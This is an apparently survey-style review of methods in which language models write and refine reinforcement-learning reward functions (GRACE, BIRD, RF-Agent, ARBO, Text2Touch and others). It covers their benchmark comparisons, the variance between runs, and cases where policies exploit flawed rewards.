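D(s) = exp(r(s)) / [exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)]

D(s) works like an estimated probability that state s came from the expert, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes the recorded action. If π(a|s) is 0.5, a reward function that gives 3 to every expert state and −3 to every other state has a fitness of −0.12, close to the maximum of 0. Giving 0 to every state lowers the fitness to −1.50.

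GRACE evolves a population of functions, as REvolve does, and keeps 20 of them over about 100 generations. The language model sees a parent function's code, a sample of states that the function scored incorrectly and the reward it gave each one, then writes a corrected version. In one run, an early function had the wrong code number for yellow and didn't recognise boxes. Both errors were gone ten iterations later. An early test for success also accepted a target that was anywhere next to the agent or no longer visible, while the later version required the target to be directly in front of the agent.

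After this search, GRACE can train a policy on the best function, add the policy's behaviour to the bad examples and search again. Sapora and colleagues did this ten times for each MuJoCo task but found it unnecessary for the other two environments.

**BabyAI** is a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". The expert recordings came from a program that solves the levels perfectly. With eight expert and eight random recordings per task, GRACE's reward functions separated expert states from the others in new recordings with an accuracy of 1.0 on all 20 tasks. A single expert recording also gave useful results. With enough expert recordings, accuracy reached 0.95 using only one random recording.

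Eight is less surprising because the function only had to recognise a finished task, which is easier than recognising good play. BabyAI episodes end at success, so Sapora and colleagues counted only the last state of each expert recording as a good example. When one function covered many tasks, it also received the instruction as text.

They then trained policies for ten million steps on GRACE's rewards and on the true rewards, which pay only for success. They also ran GAIL, which trains a neural network to tell expert behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent for fooling it. GAIL had 2,000 expert recordings per task, because with eight it almost always failed. These are some of the success rates:

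| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open a door at a described location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Pick up an object | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Put two balls in the right rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Many tasks, one reward function | 95% | 31% | 92% |

Agents trained with GRACE's rewards did at least as well as agents trained with the true reward on 16 of the 20 individual tasks, and much better on several, since GRACE's functions also reward getting closer to the target. The functions had perfect accuracy on recordings for every task, but on seven tasks the agents trained with them succeeded 35% of the time or less. Six of those seven were also hard to learn from the true reward, so most of the failures probably come from the difficulty of training. The exception is the matching-door task,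 which agents could learn from the true reward but mostly failed with GRACE's.

Some functions also rewarded the wrong goal. GRACE's functions for the two-door task often left out the order in which the agent had to open the doors. Those for the two-ball task sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. Random agents rarely open both doors in the wrong order or drop both balls in the wrong place, so nothing in the recordings contradicted these mistakes. Sapora and colleagues note that one suitable bad example would fix each.

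On four MuJoCo running and hopping tasks, policies trained on GRACE's rewards with GPT-4o reached 77% to 97% of the return of policies trained on the true reward. They scored higher than GAIL with 200 recordings on three tasks but lower on the humanoid (5,809 compared with 6,521), probably because the language model struggles to reason about long lists of numbers. Each reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

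The published reward for the Hopper, a one-legged robot, shows how little the fitness measure depends on whether the code matches its stated reasons. According to a comment in the code, expert states usually have negative values for the first two state variables and should get a bonus for them. The line below adds twice the negative value, which is a penalty, and a later line penalises negative values again. A value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5, compared with 2 for a value of +1. The reward probably works because it also adds three times the sixth variable, which is forward speed in the standard environment.

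AndroidWorld tests agents that operate phone apps. The expert recordings were of people using the Clock app, 12 setting a timer and 16 starting or pausing a stopwatch. The bad examples came mostly from other apps, such as Calendar, so a program could reject many of them by recognising the wrong screen. The timer reward is more specific. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for correct leading digits, and 100 for the exact time. Sapora and colleagues trained agents on three Clock tasks but reported only their average success, which could hide a failure on one of them.

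When GRACE writes one reward for many tasks, the code gradually becomes a small library. The language model created many new functions during the first ten generations, then mostly reused existing ones, such as a function that finds the agent's position. A module that summarises the goals was rarely used until the model reorganised the code at generation 30, after which many other parts of the program called it. Shared functions shorten the code that a person has to read, but an error in one affects every task that uses it.

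GRACE has a separate repair step for reward functions that fit the recordings but train agents badly. The language model receives complete expert recordings with the reward at each step, and must revise the function so that the reward rises steadily over each recording. On the two-door task, agents trained on an earlier reward that was correct but gave too little guidance got stuck. They solved the task after this repair.

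### A correct ranking and a useless policy

A reward can pass the check and still encourage the wrong behaviour. In one example, an agent stands in a corridor, 10 cells from its goal. The reward is 0.2 for each step towards the goal and 1 for arriving. In one recording, an expert walks straight to the goal and scores 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3.0. In the other, a novice stops after three steps and scores 0.6. The reward ranks the two correctly, so its alignment coefficient is 1, the highest possible value.

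Now a learning algorithm looks for the behaviour with the highest return. An agent that steps forward and back for 100 steps makes 50 forward steps and earns 10, more than three times as much as the expert, without ever getting anywhere. (The section on how generated rewards fail during training returns to excessive intermediate rewards, under the name of reward flooding.)

The repair is to charge 0.2 for each step away from the goal:

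| Behaviour | Original reward | With the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Expert walks to the goal | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Novice stops after three steps | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Agent steps back and forth 100 times | 10.0 | 0 |

The step rewards are now a potential-based shaping term, with the potential Φ(s) = −0.2 × (distance to the goal) and γ = 1. Only the two ends of a walk count, so the step rewards add up to

0.2 × (distance at the start − distance at the end)

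which can't exceed 2, however long the agent walks. The only way to earn 3 is to arrive.

The two versions of the reward differ only in the value they give a step backwards. Neither the expert's recording nor the novice's contains such a step, so each recording gets the same return under both versions, and no score based on these recordings can distinguish the versions.

Adding a recording of the back-and-forth agent would help some of the checks. If a person ranks it last, the original reward orders one pair correctly and two incorrectly, and its alignment coefficient drops from 1 to −0.33. The recording would also count against the reward in PROF, which compares total returns. The reward would still pass CARD's check, because the expert earns 0.3 per step, the novice 0.2 and the back-and-forth agent only 0.1. But before anyone can record this behaviour, someone has to think of it or train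 an agent that discovers it. GRACE's extra rounds of policy training can discover such behaviour, but they require the training that the check was supposed to avoid.

Good instructions can prevent the problem earlier. In PROF's prompt, Sun and colleagues ask GPT-4o to reward steps that help progress and penalise those that hinder it, and they recommend rewarding the change in distance. A reader can also compare the total rewards for finishing and for waiting by hand. GRACE's published BabyAI reward gives 100 for success and at most 0.5 per step for standing beside the target. An episode lasts 100 steps, so waiting there earns at most 50, which is less than the reward for finishing.

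Rankings of single recordings can also fail to show how a reward treats risk. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, which ranks the three outcomes sensibly. But a policy that crashes one time in ten and otherwise drives safely has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks this policy above staying parked, which many people would not do. To address this, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* lets people compare distributions of outcomes. The formula in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses pairs of recordings, and it would give this reward the highest possible score if these three outcomes were the only ones to rank.

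### Low error, bad policies, and the distance between rewards

The corridor is one case of a general problem. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a test on recorded data can guarantee a reward's accuracy only for data of the same kind. Training changes the data, because the agent moves towards the states with the highest rewards, including those whose rewards are high by mistake. If a reward is wrong about one recorded state in a thousand, its average error may be tiny, yet a policy can learn to spend nearly all its time in that state.

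A small error in a reward can be harmful even when the recordings cover everything. If a reward R always lies between −1 and 1, then 0.001R and −0.001R never differ by more than 0.002, but the best policy for one is the worst for the other. Large differences can be harmless, since multiplying a reward by 1,000 doesn't change the ranking of policies.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance that ignores such harmless differences. EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, first removes any potential-based shaping from each reward:

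C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters S, S′ and A stand for states and an action drawn at random. If someone adds shaping to R, the extra terms cancel and C(R) stays the same. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

The distance is 0 for rewards that are equivalent on those transitions, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. In a small grid world, the distance between a sparse reward and a shaped version of it was 0. Two other rewards had the same best route, but the distance between them was 0.27 because they gave different penalties for slipping off a cliff. Training in a grid where agents never slip would not have revealed this difference.

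EPIC also comes with a guarantee. If R_A is the true reward and R_B the one used for training, the return lost by following R_B's best policy is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖ measures the size of the true reward. K depends on how well the chosen transitions cover the behaviour of both rewards' best policies. If one of these policies is certain to make a particular move at some point, and that move is one in 10,000 of the chosen transitions, K is at least 10,000 and the bound is useless in practice. If the move is missing altogether, no K is large enough. The step backwards in the corridor is missing from both recordings, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

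Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this weakness. An agent had to steer around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage was identical to the true reward except near one distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on random behaviour, compared with 0.069 for a reward model fitted to preferences. The distance was almost zero when measured on expert behaviour. But the policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the preference model and −5.2 for the true reward. Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 when measured on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, because the expert moves got the agent around the wall and the random ones took it away from the usual route.

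EPIC needs a true reward for comparison, so it suits benchmarks better than new tasks, where nobody has written one yet. Skalse and colleagues also proved that it doesn't bound the worst-case loss under the measure of loss they consider most relevant. Their own STARC distances do bound it, for all pairs of policies instead of only the best ones. Calculating them also requires knowing how the environment responds to each action.

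## How well agents trained on these rewards perform

Reward functions that all look reasonable can train very different policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example from a run of Eureka on a Meta-World task in which a robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, which all passed the checks for working code. Each then trained one policy for a million steps. The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

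Given that spread, a system that tries eight rewards and keeps the best has a large advantage over one that writes a single reward. This makes published results hard to compare, because papers differ in how many rewards they try, which language model writes them and which algorithm trains the policies. The same paper introduces BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design), software for comparing methods under equal conditions.

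### Six methods with equal budgets

BIRD treats every method as a version of one loop: write rewards, check the code, train policies, evaluate them and choose what to keep. A configuration file records how a method does each step, and methods that do a step the same way run the same code for it. Eureka and RDA, for example, score policies differently but share the code that ranks them, so a difference in tie-breaking can't affect the comparison.

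BIRD's developers wrote configurations for 14 published methods and compared six of them: Eureka, REvolve (in its automatic version), R*, CARD, RDA and RF-Agent, a tree search explained below. They used 21 tasks: ten from Meta-World, five from MuJoCo, four from Assistax and two from HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. For every method except CARD, each search had five rounds of eight rewards, and the developers trained a policy on each reward, for a total of 40 policies. CARD produces one reward per round and used about a tenth of the training, and they ran it only on Meta-World and MuJoCo.

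All the methods used the same learning algorithm on a given suite, which was PPO with default settings on Meta-World and MuJoCo. The developers chose a modest algorithm because a stronger one solves several Meta-World tasks with almost any sensible reward, which hides the differences between rewards.

REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another by more than the uncertainty in the results. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than one would expect given that it had a tenth of the training.

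RDA was the only one of the six that never received the benchmark score, and its results were more uneven on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The developers suspect that video shows too little in these suites. It is harder to see whether a robot has properly washed a patient in bed than whether it has pressed a button.

Later rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains. Most of the reward functions were weighted sums, and revisions mainly changed the weights. For four methods, the developers also measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the hand-written reference reward. On Meta-World the average distance was 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, so even the first drafts had a lot in common with the reference rewards. Revision improved the policies but rarely brought the rewards closer to the reference. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly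 in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. The distance had almost no correlation with the benchmark score.

Revision helped mainly on tasks that the first drafts didn't solve. The developers had Eureka write 16 rewards in total and varied the number of rounds. On seven of the ten Meta-World tasks, it made no difference whether the model wrote all 16 at once or one at a time with feedback. On opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object, writing all 16 at once did worst. With 80 rewards in total, starting with large rounds and ending with small ones, or the reverse, did about as well as keeping the rounds the same size.

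### Which design choices help

BIRD's developers also tested 30 design choices one at a time, by adding each to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. They used nine tasks and ran every search five times. They measured a choice's effect relative to the usual spread of scores on a task:

Δ = (score with the choice − score without it) / (standard deviation without it)

If scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a choice that raises the average to 0.6 has an effect of 0.5. Only four choices clearly helped:

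- Evaluating the policy from the point in training at which it earned the most reward, instead of the final policy. The reward here is the one the policy trained on, so this needs no benchmark score.
- Giving the language model a summary of the feedback.
- Selecting rewards by the task success of their policies.
- Keeping four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, 95% confidence intervals would still show about one apparent benefit by chance, so one of these four could be a fluke.

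Some choices that earlier papers found important had no clear benefit. One is feedback on individual reward components, without which Eureka did much worse in 2023. Claude Opus 5 may need less guidance than GPT-4 did, but the developers did not test this by varying the model. Keeping a population of rewards, which is REvolve's main idea, did not clearly help the other methods either, so it is unclear why REvolve did best. Effects varied a lot between tasks, and nine tasks are too few to rule out small benefits.

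The developers then tried to build a better method out of simple parts. They started from RDA and tested 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not mastered. They stopped when one configuration beat RDA by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This method, ERA-U, adds five choices to RDA:

- The language model describes its design before writing the code, as in RF-Agent.
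- The system evaluates the policy from the point where it earned the most reward.
- The model judge scores each policy twice, on a continuous scale.
- The judge sees values from the simulator's state as well as images.
- A new reward replaces the current one only if its policy gets a higher score.

ERA-S differs only in ranking policies by the reference reward (or, on Meta-World, by success) instead of the judge's scores. The developers did no further tuning for it.

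In a ranking over all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA. ERA-U's lead over REvolve was probably within the uncertainty, since the developers describe REvolve as the one supervised method that ERA-U did not outrank. The two new methods stayed first and second when the developers left out the seven tasks they had used during development. Every method got full marks on one task. Of the other 20, ERA-S had the highest average on nine and ERA-U on three, the two tied on one, and older methods led on seven.

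It is hard to say which of the five additions mattered most. The configuration before ERA-U only matched RDA, but it had about a third as much training. ERA-U then both selected the best point in training and used the full training budget.

The developers tried checking reward functions before training, but dropped the idea. A program compared the rewards that each new function gave to an expert policy and a random one, and would have rejected any function that favoured the random policy. It rejected none of about 600 functions, so a check this easy to pass apparently saves no training when a strong model writes rewards for these tasks.

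### Searching a tree of rewards

Eureka revises only the latest winner, and REvolve keeps only rewards that score well enough to join its population. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, kept every reward in a tree, in which each new reward branches off from the one it revises. To decide what to revise next, the program starts at the root and at each fork follows the branch with the highest value of

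U = q + λ · [ √(2 ln(N + 1) / n) + v ]

Here q is the quality of the rewards found on that branch so far, scaled from 0 to 1. N is the number of visits to the fork and n is the number of visits to the branch, so the square root is larger for branches the search has visited less often. The term v is a bonus for rewards that the language model predicts will produce expert behaviour. This bonus helps early on, when most policies score close to zero. The weight λ shrinks during the search.

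Suppose the search has visited a fork eight times, following branch A six times (quality 0.9) and branch B twice (quality 0.7). If we ignore v, a λ of 0.4 gives 1.24 for A and 1.29 for B, so the search tries B. Once λ has fallen to 0.1, the values are 0.99 and 0.85, and the search returns to A.

After choosing a reward, the system asks the language model to change the reward's structure, change only the reward's weights, borrow components from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, study the sequence of revisions that led to this reward, or write a deliberately different one.

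Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka and the automatic version of REvolve on seven Isaac Gym tasks, with 80 rewards per search. They used the same kind of normalised score as the Eureka paper, with 0 for the sparse reward and 1 for the human-written one. One task, opening a cabinet, has a large influence on their averages. The human reward scored only 0.11 there and the sparse reward 0.04, so RF-Agent's 0.79 becomes a normalised score of nearly 11. The table therefore also gives averages without the cabinet, calculated from the published results:

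| Method | GPT-4o-mini, all tasks | GPT-4o-mini, no cabinet | GPT-4o, all tasks | GPT-4o, no cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| REvolve | 0.67 | 0.88 | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 | 2.68 | 1.34 |

RF-Agent led in every column, but when the cabinet is excluded, its lead was much smaller with GPT-4o, the stronger model, than with GPT-4o-mini. Switching Eureka from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o helped about as much as switching from Eureka to RF-Agent.

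On ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and raised the budget to 512 rewards per search. Eureka and REvolve had less than half the human reward's success rate on some tasks, such as stacking blocks and twisting off a bottle cap, while RF-Agent matched or slightly beat the human reward. These gains require a lot of computing, and they acknowledge that RF-Agent does not reduce the number of policies to train.

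### An agent that directs its own search

A fixed search rule can leave most of its results unused. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) examined the logs of one tree search on a door-closing task and found that 79% of the rewards never appeared in a later prompt. Their system, ARBO, instead runs the language model as an agent that chooses which earlier results to look at. The model has a folder containing every earlier reward, with its score, the values of its components during training and any error messages. It searches these files with command-line tools, keeps notes on what may have gone wrong, and decides how many rewards to write and which earlier ones to build on.

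The agent can't edit the records or run the evaluation itself. It also follows a schedule, because without one it may keep refining its best reward for too long. For the first five rounds, it is prompted to try new designs. After that it refines the best reward, but if 20 rounds pass without an improvement, it has to try new designs again for up to five rounds.

Li and colleagues compared ARBO with Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R* and ShinkaEvolve, a general system for evolving programs. Every method used the model MiniMax-M2.7 and could try 128 rewards per task, or 72 for walking robots. These are some of the success rates on the two-handed tasks:

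| Method | Grasp and place | Stack blocks | Bottle cap | Kettle | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBO | 0.984 | 0.812 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.918 |
| Eureka | 0.527 | 0.529 | 0.873 | 0.965 | 0.792 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.330 | 0.917 | 0.609 | 0.986 | 0.741 |
| RF-Agent | 0.366 | 0.170 | 0.837 | 0.994 | 0.707 |
| REvolve | 0.510 | 0.323 | 0.695 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
| R* | 0.339 | 0.352 | 0.434 | 0.958 | 0.640 |

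ARBO's average is 29.9% above the mean of the other five and 16% above Eureka's. More than half of its lead over Eureka comes from grasping and placing an object and from stacking blocks. After 64 rewards, ARBO had already passed the other methods' final scores on easy, medium and hard tasks. The table gives the best policy each search found, and every search trained with the same random seed, so a new policy trained on the same reward could do worse.

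ARBO's advantage depended on how much information the environment provides during training. When the agents controlled traffic lights, where delays give feedback at every step, all the methods finished at nearly the same level, with ARBO slightly behind the average of the others. With walking robots, ARBO improved faster, but the others mostly caught up. The largest gap was in running a simulated power grid for four weeks at a time. Agents trained on ARBO's reward completed more of the 16 test scenarios than any other agents. Those trained on ShinkaEvolve's completed a few, and the rest completed none. Failures on the grid are hard to diagnose from a score alone, which may be why access to full records helped.

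Tests that removed parts of the system support this explanation. Hiding the records of earlier rewards hurt performance more than removing the agent's notes. A standard coding agent without ARBO's framework did just as well on traffic lights but lost most of the gain on the power grid. ARBO also needs a capable model. It achieved almost nothing with MiniMax-Text-01, which does not reason step by step before answering.

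Methods that try the same number of rewards can use very different numbers of tokens. ARBO processed about 199,000 tokens for each reward it tried on the two-handed tasks, compared with about 7,400 for Eureka. Policy training still uses more resources, since training and evaluating a policy on a single reward for the kettle task took more than two hours on average.

### Different winners in different papers

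Two other recent systems aim to preserve good ideas between rounds. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores reward components separately, estimates how much each one contributes, and returns to the previous set when a round fails. Its reported results are 25.2% better than strong baselines on locomotion and 6.6% better on manipulation. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the 16 rewards in each round among three prompts: one for new ideas, one for cautious refinements, and one for combinations of the five best rewards so far.

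Each of these papers concludes that its own method is best, but they disagree about the older ones:

| Paper | Language model | Tasks | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 7 in Isaac Gym | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 | RF-Agent |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 6 in Isaac Gym | 1.46 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.49 (R2E) |
| Li and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.7 | 10 two-handed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.92 (ARBO) |

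The first two rows are normalised scores and the last is a success rate, so results can only be compared within a row. Eureka comes last of the three older methods in two papers and first in the third. The cabinet task distorts the results of Chang and colleagues too. Without it, the averages calculated from the individual tasks are 1.13 for Eureka, 1.19 for REvolve, 1.26 for RF-Agent and 1.36 for R2E. The order stays the same, but the gaps are much smaller. In BIRD's comparison, REvolve was ahead and RF-Agent had no clear advantage, although RF-Agent ran for only five rounds there instead of its usual 11.

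Some of this disagreement comes from differences in tasks, budgets and language models. Researchers also tend to know their own method best, and may set up a competitor's less well. This applies to ERA-S and ERA-U too. A lead of 10% or 20% in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that a method would do better on a new task.

### Variation between runs

The same method gives very different results from one run to the next. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) ran Eureka and their own system, LEARN-Opt, ten times each on five tasks in Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym. Both systems used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and tried eight rewards per round.

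LEARN-Opt has no benchmark score. It reads a description of the robot and the goal, and the language model writes its own programs for measuring success. Three of these programs each choose a favourite policy, and the majority decides. Cardenoso and Caarls then graded the final rewards with ordinary benchmark scores, which LEARN-Opt had not seen. They trained new policies on each final reward with four random seeds that the search had not used:

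| Task | Original reward | Eureka, average of 10 | Eureka, best of 10 | LEARN-Opt, average of 10 | LEARN-Opt, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Balancing a pole, error × 1,000 | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |

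Higher is better in the first three rows and lower is better in the last two. On all five tasks, both systems did worse on average than the original hand-written reward. Each system's best of ten runs beat the original on four tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that a user has to run the whole search several times. If one search has a 20% chance of beating the original reward, ten searches have an 89% chance of beating it at least once, but they take ten times as much computation.

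A user also has to recognise the best of the ten. Cardenoso and Caarls used benchmark scores to pick it, but someone who needs LEARN-Opt because no such score exists could not do that. Benchmark scores also made the searches more reliable. When LEARN-Opt could use them during the search, its average on the ant rose from 5.30 to 7.01, about the same as the original reward's average.

Some rewards worked well only with the random seed that the search had used. The best cabinet reward from LEARN-Opt scored 0.82 with that seed and 0.52 with the others. This matters to someone who wants to reuse the reward, for example to train a policy for a slightly different robot, but not to someone who wants one good policy and can keep the one already trained.

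The small model probably made the averages worse. But Cardenoso and Caarls also tried LEARN-Opt with several other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the average reward was still worse than the original for almost all of them. The better results in the original Eureka paper don't contradict these averages, because they came from GPT-4 and from the best of five searches.

### High scores and odd behaviour

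All these comparisons assume that a policy with a high benchmark score does what people want. Two of BIRD's developers tested this by watching 257 video clips of trained policies on 22 tasks, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated how fully the policy had done the task from 1 to 5. Except on MuJoCo, they also rated, on the same scale, how natural it looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected someone to do the task.

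The table compares people's ratings of completion with the benchmark scores, both rescaled from 0 to 1. The correlation is 1 if people and the benchmark put the clips in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Suite | Clips | Correlation (95% interval) | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
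| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | 0.33 | 0.10 |

On the simple robot-arm tasks, people and the benchmark mostly agreed. On Assistax, people were too generous, because they could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose but often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right place. On HumanoidBench, people were harsher than the benchmark. The benchmark rewards staying upright and moving forward, but people often did not regard the result as walking.

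Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed their limbs. To test whether reinforcement learning was the cause, the developers wrote two simple control programs by hand, one that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. The reference reward itself therefore gives high rewards to these movements, so a better method of maximizing it would not get rid of them.

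A policy for scratching a patient's itch was more worrying. It scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored badly on Assistax's separate reward for patients' preferences.

The study was small, and both raters were also authors on the paper. Only 24 clips had completion ratings from both, with a correlation of 0.83, and only 17 had naturalness ratings from both, with a correlation of 0.54. But there was little doubt that the humanoids looked unnatural, since 70 of the 73 ratings of their naturalness were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73. Naturalness was less of a problem overall, with low ratings for 11 of the 75 clips that had high completion ratings.

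Claude Opus 5, the model judge in the experiments, also rated how fully policies had done their tasks. People's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the score was low or high. The judge's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as people's for low-scoring policies and slightly closer for middling ones, but for high-scoring policies they differed from it by about 0.42 on average. Flaws in the benchmark scores could account for some of this difference, but people's ratings were much closer to the same scores. Methods such as RDA and ERA-U rely on a judge to rank policies, so their rankings could become less reliable as the policies improve.

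The judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed this, and the developers re-recorded the clips from a better angle. They also found task descriptions that were wrong. They conclude that a judge needs access to whatever decides success, such as the robot's speed for a task about speed, and they advise against relying on current models as the only check on a system that improves itself. Having people review only low-confidence ratings would not solve this. In the study, low-confidence human ratings were no less accurate than medium-confidence ones, although the differences were too small to be certain.

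### From simulation to real robots

A policy that does well in a simulator can fail on a real robot, because friction, weight and motor response are never exactly the same. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had a language model deal with this problem as well as write the reward. They first ran Eureka with an added instruction to consider safety, such as smooth and stable movement. Without that instruction, a search for high simulated scores tends to favour rewards that overwork the motors. Adding a safety penalty to a finished reward instead could make the robot overly cautious.

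They then tested the resulting policy in simulation, changing one physical property at a time to find the range of values over which it still worked. The language model used these ranges to select which properties to vary in a final round of training, and by how much. For example, if the policy worked with friction from 0.3 to 3, the model might set a training range of 0.5 to 2. A policy trained in many slightly different simulators is more likely to work in the real world.

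On several real surfaces, a four-legged robot trained in this way walked 34% faster and 20% farther than one trained with a reward and variations designed by humans. A robot hand turned a cube almost 300% more in the same time than one trained with the human-designed setup, though that figure is for the best of several policies. The four-legged robot also learned to balance on a yoga ball for minutes, a task for which no human-designed setup existed. These results don't show how much the reward contributed, because Ma and colleagues changed both the reward and the physics of the training.

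*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the reward in an existing training setup to isolate its effect. The task was to turn an object about any of three axes, without dropping it, using the fingertips of a four-fingered robot hand. The fingertips had touch sensors, and the palm could face up or down. Researchers had already solved this task with a carefully tuned human-designed reward, which served as the baseline.

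Eureka's original prompt failed completely. The simulator has more than 70 variables, and the language models often confused their names and types, so Field and colleagues listed every variable with its type in the sample first line of the function. They also let the model set the sizes of the success bonus and the penalty for dropping the object. Eureka had added a bonus of fixed size, which could be huge or negligible compared with the reward the model wrote.

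The tests covered 2,000 rewards from five language models, using the original prompt and two changes to it, a list of variables and an adjustable bonus and penalty, alone and together. The solve rate was the share of attempts in which the hand completed more than one of the small rotations that make up the task. With the original prompt, or with only the list of variables, the solve rate was 0% for every model. With only the adjustable bonus and penalty, it was 10% for Llama 3.1, 16% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0% for the other three. With both changes, it ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 to 84% for GPT-4o, and most rewards from most models still failed.

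To save time, Field and colleagues tested each reward with 150 million steps of training and then trained on the best ones for 8 billion. The final policies in simulation could use exact information about the object's position and speed, which a real hand doesn't have. A second policy therefore learned to copy the first from only the touch sensors and the positions and movements of the joints. This second policy controlled the real hand, without further training, on ten household objects:

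| Reward | Variables used | Lines of code | Rotations, simulated | Seconds before end, simulated | Rotations, real | Seconds before end, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66 | 111 | 4.92 | 27.2 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7 | 24 | 5.48 | 24.1 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 35 | 5.46 | 24.4 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 43 | 5.26 | 22.9 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

An attempt lasts at most 30 seconds and ends early if, for example, the hand drops the object. The simulated figures are for the best policy trained on each reward, and that policy had exact information about the object.

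The generated rewards were much shorter than the human one. They were also simpler by Halstead volume, which measures a program's size by the number and variety of its symbols. The human reward had a volume of 2,576, while the best reward from each of the five models had a volume between 211 and 994. A typical generated reward added up a few terms for finger contact, the object's position and orientation, and success.

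On the real hand, the policy trained on DeepSeek-R1's reward made 38% more rotations than the human baseline and kept going 25% longer. It did better than the baseline in four of the six combinations of palm direction and rotation axis. With the palm up and the object turning about one of the horizontal axes, the policies from all three generated rewards did slightly worse than the baseline.

The simulated scores did not predict which reward would work best on the real hand. Of the three generated rewards that Field and colleagues tried on it, DeepSeek-R1's had the lowest score in simulation and the highest in reality. The human-written reward produced the longest attempts in simulation and the shortest in reality. Field and colleagues suggest that the generated rewards led to faster movements, which made the policies sensitive to small changes in contact. In simulation, this sensitivity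 sometimes caused failures, because the simulator treats the fingertips as rigid and so produces abrupt contact signals. The real hand's fingertips are soft and give a smoother signal, which may have let the policies detect a slipping object in time to grip it again.

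## How generated rewards fail during training

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied why generated rewards fail, which success rates alone don't show. They had language models, mainly Claude Haiku 4.5, write rewards for nine MiniGrid tasks and four MuJoCo tasks, trained policies with PPO, and looked for the causes of failure in the code.

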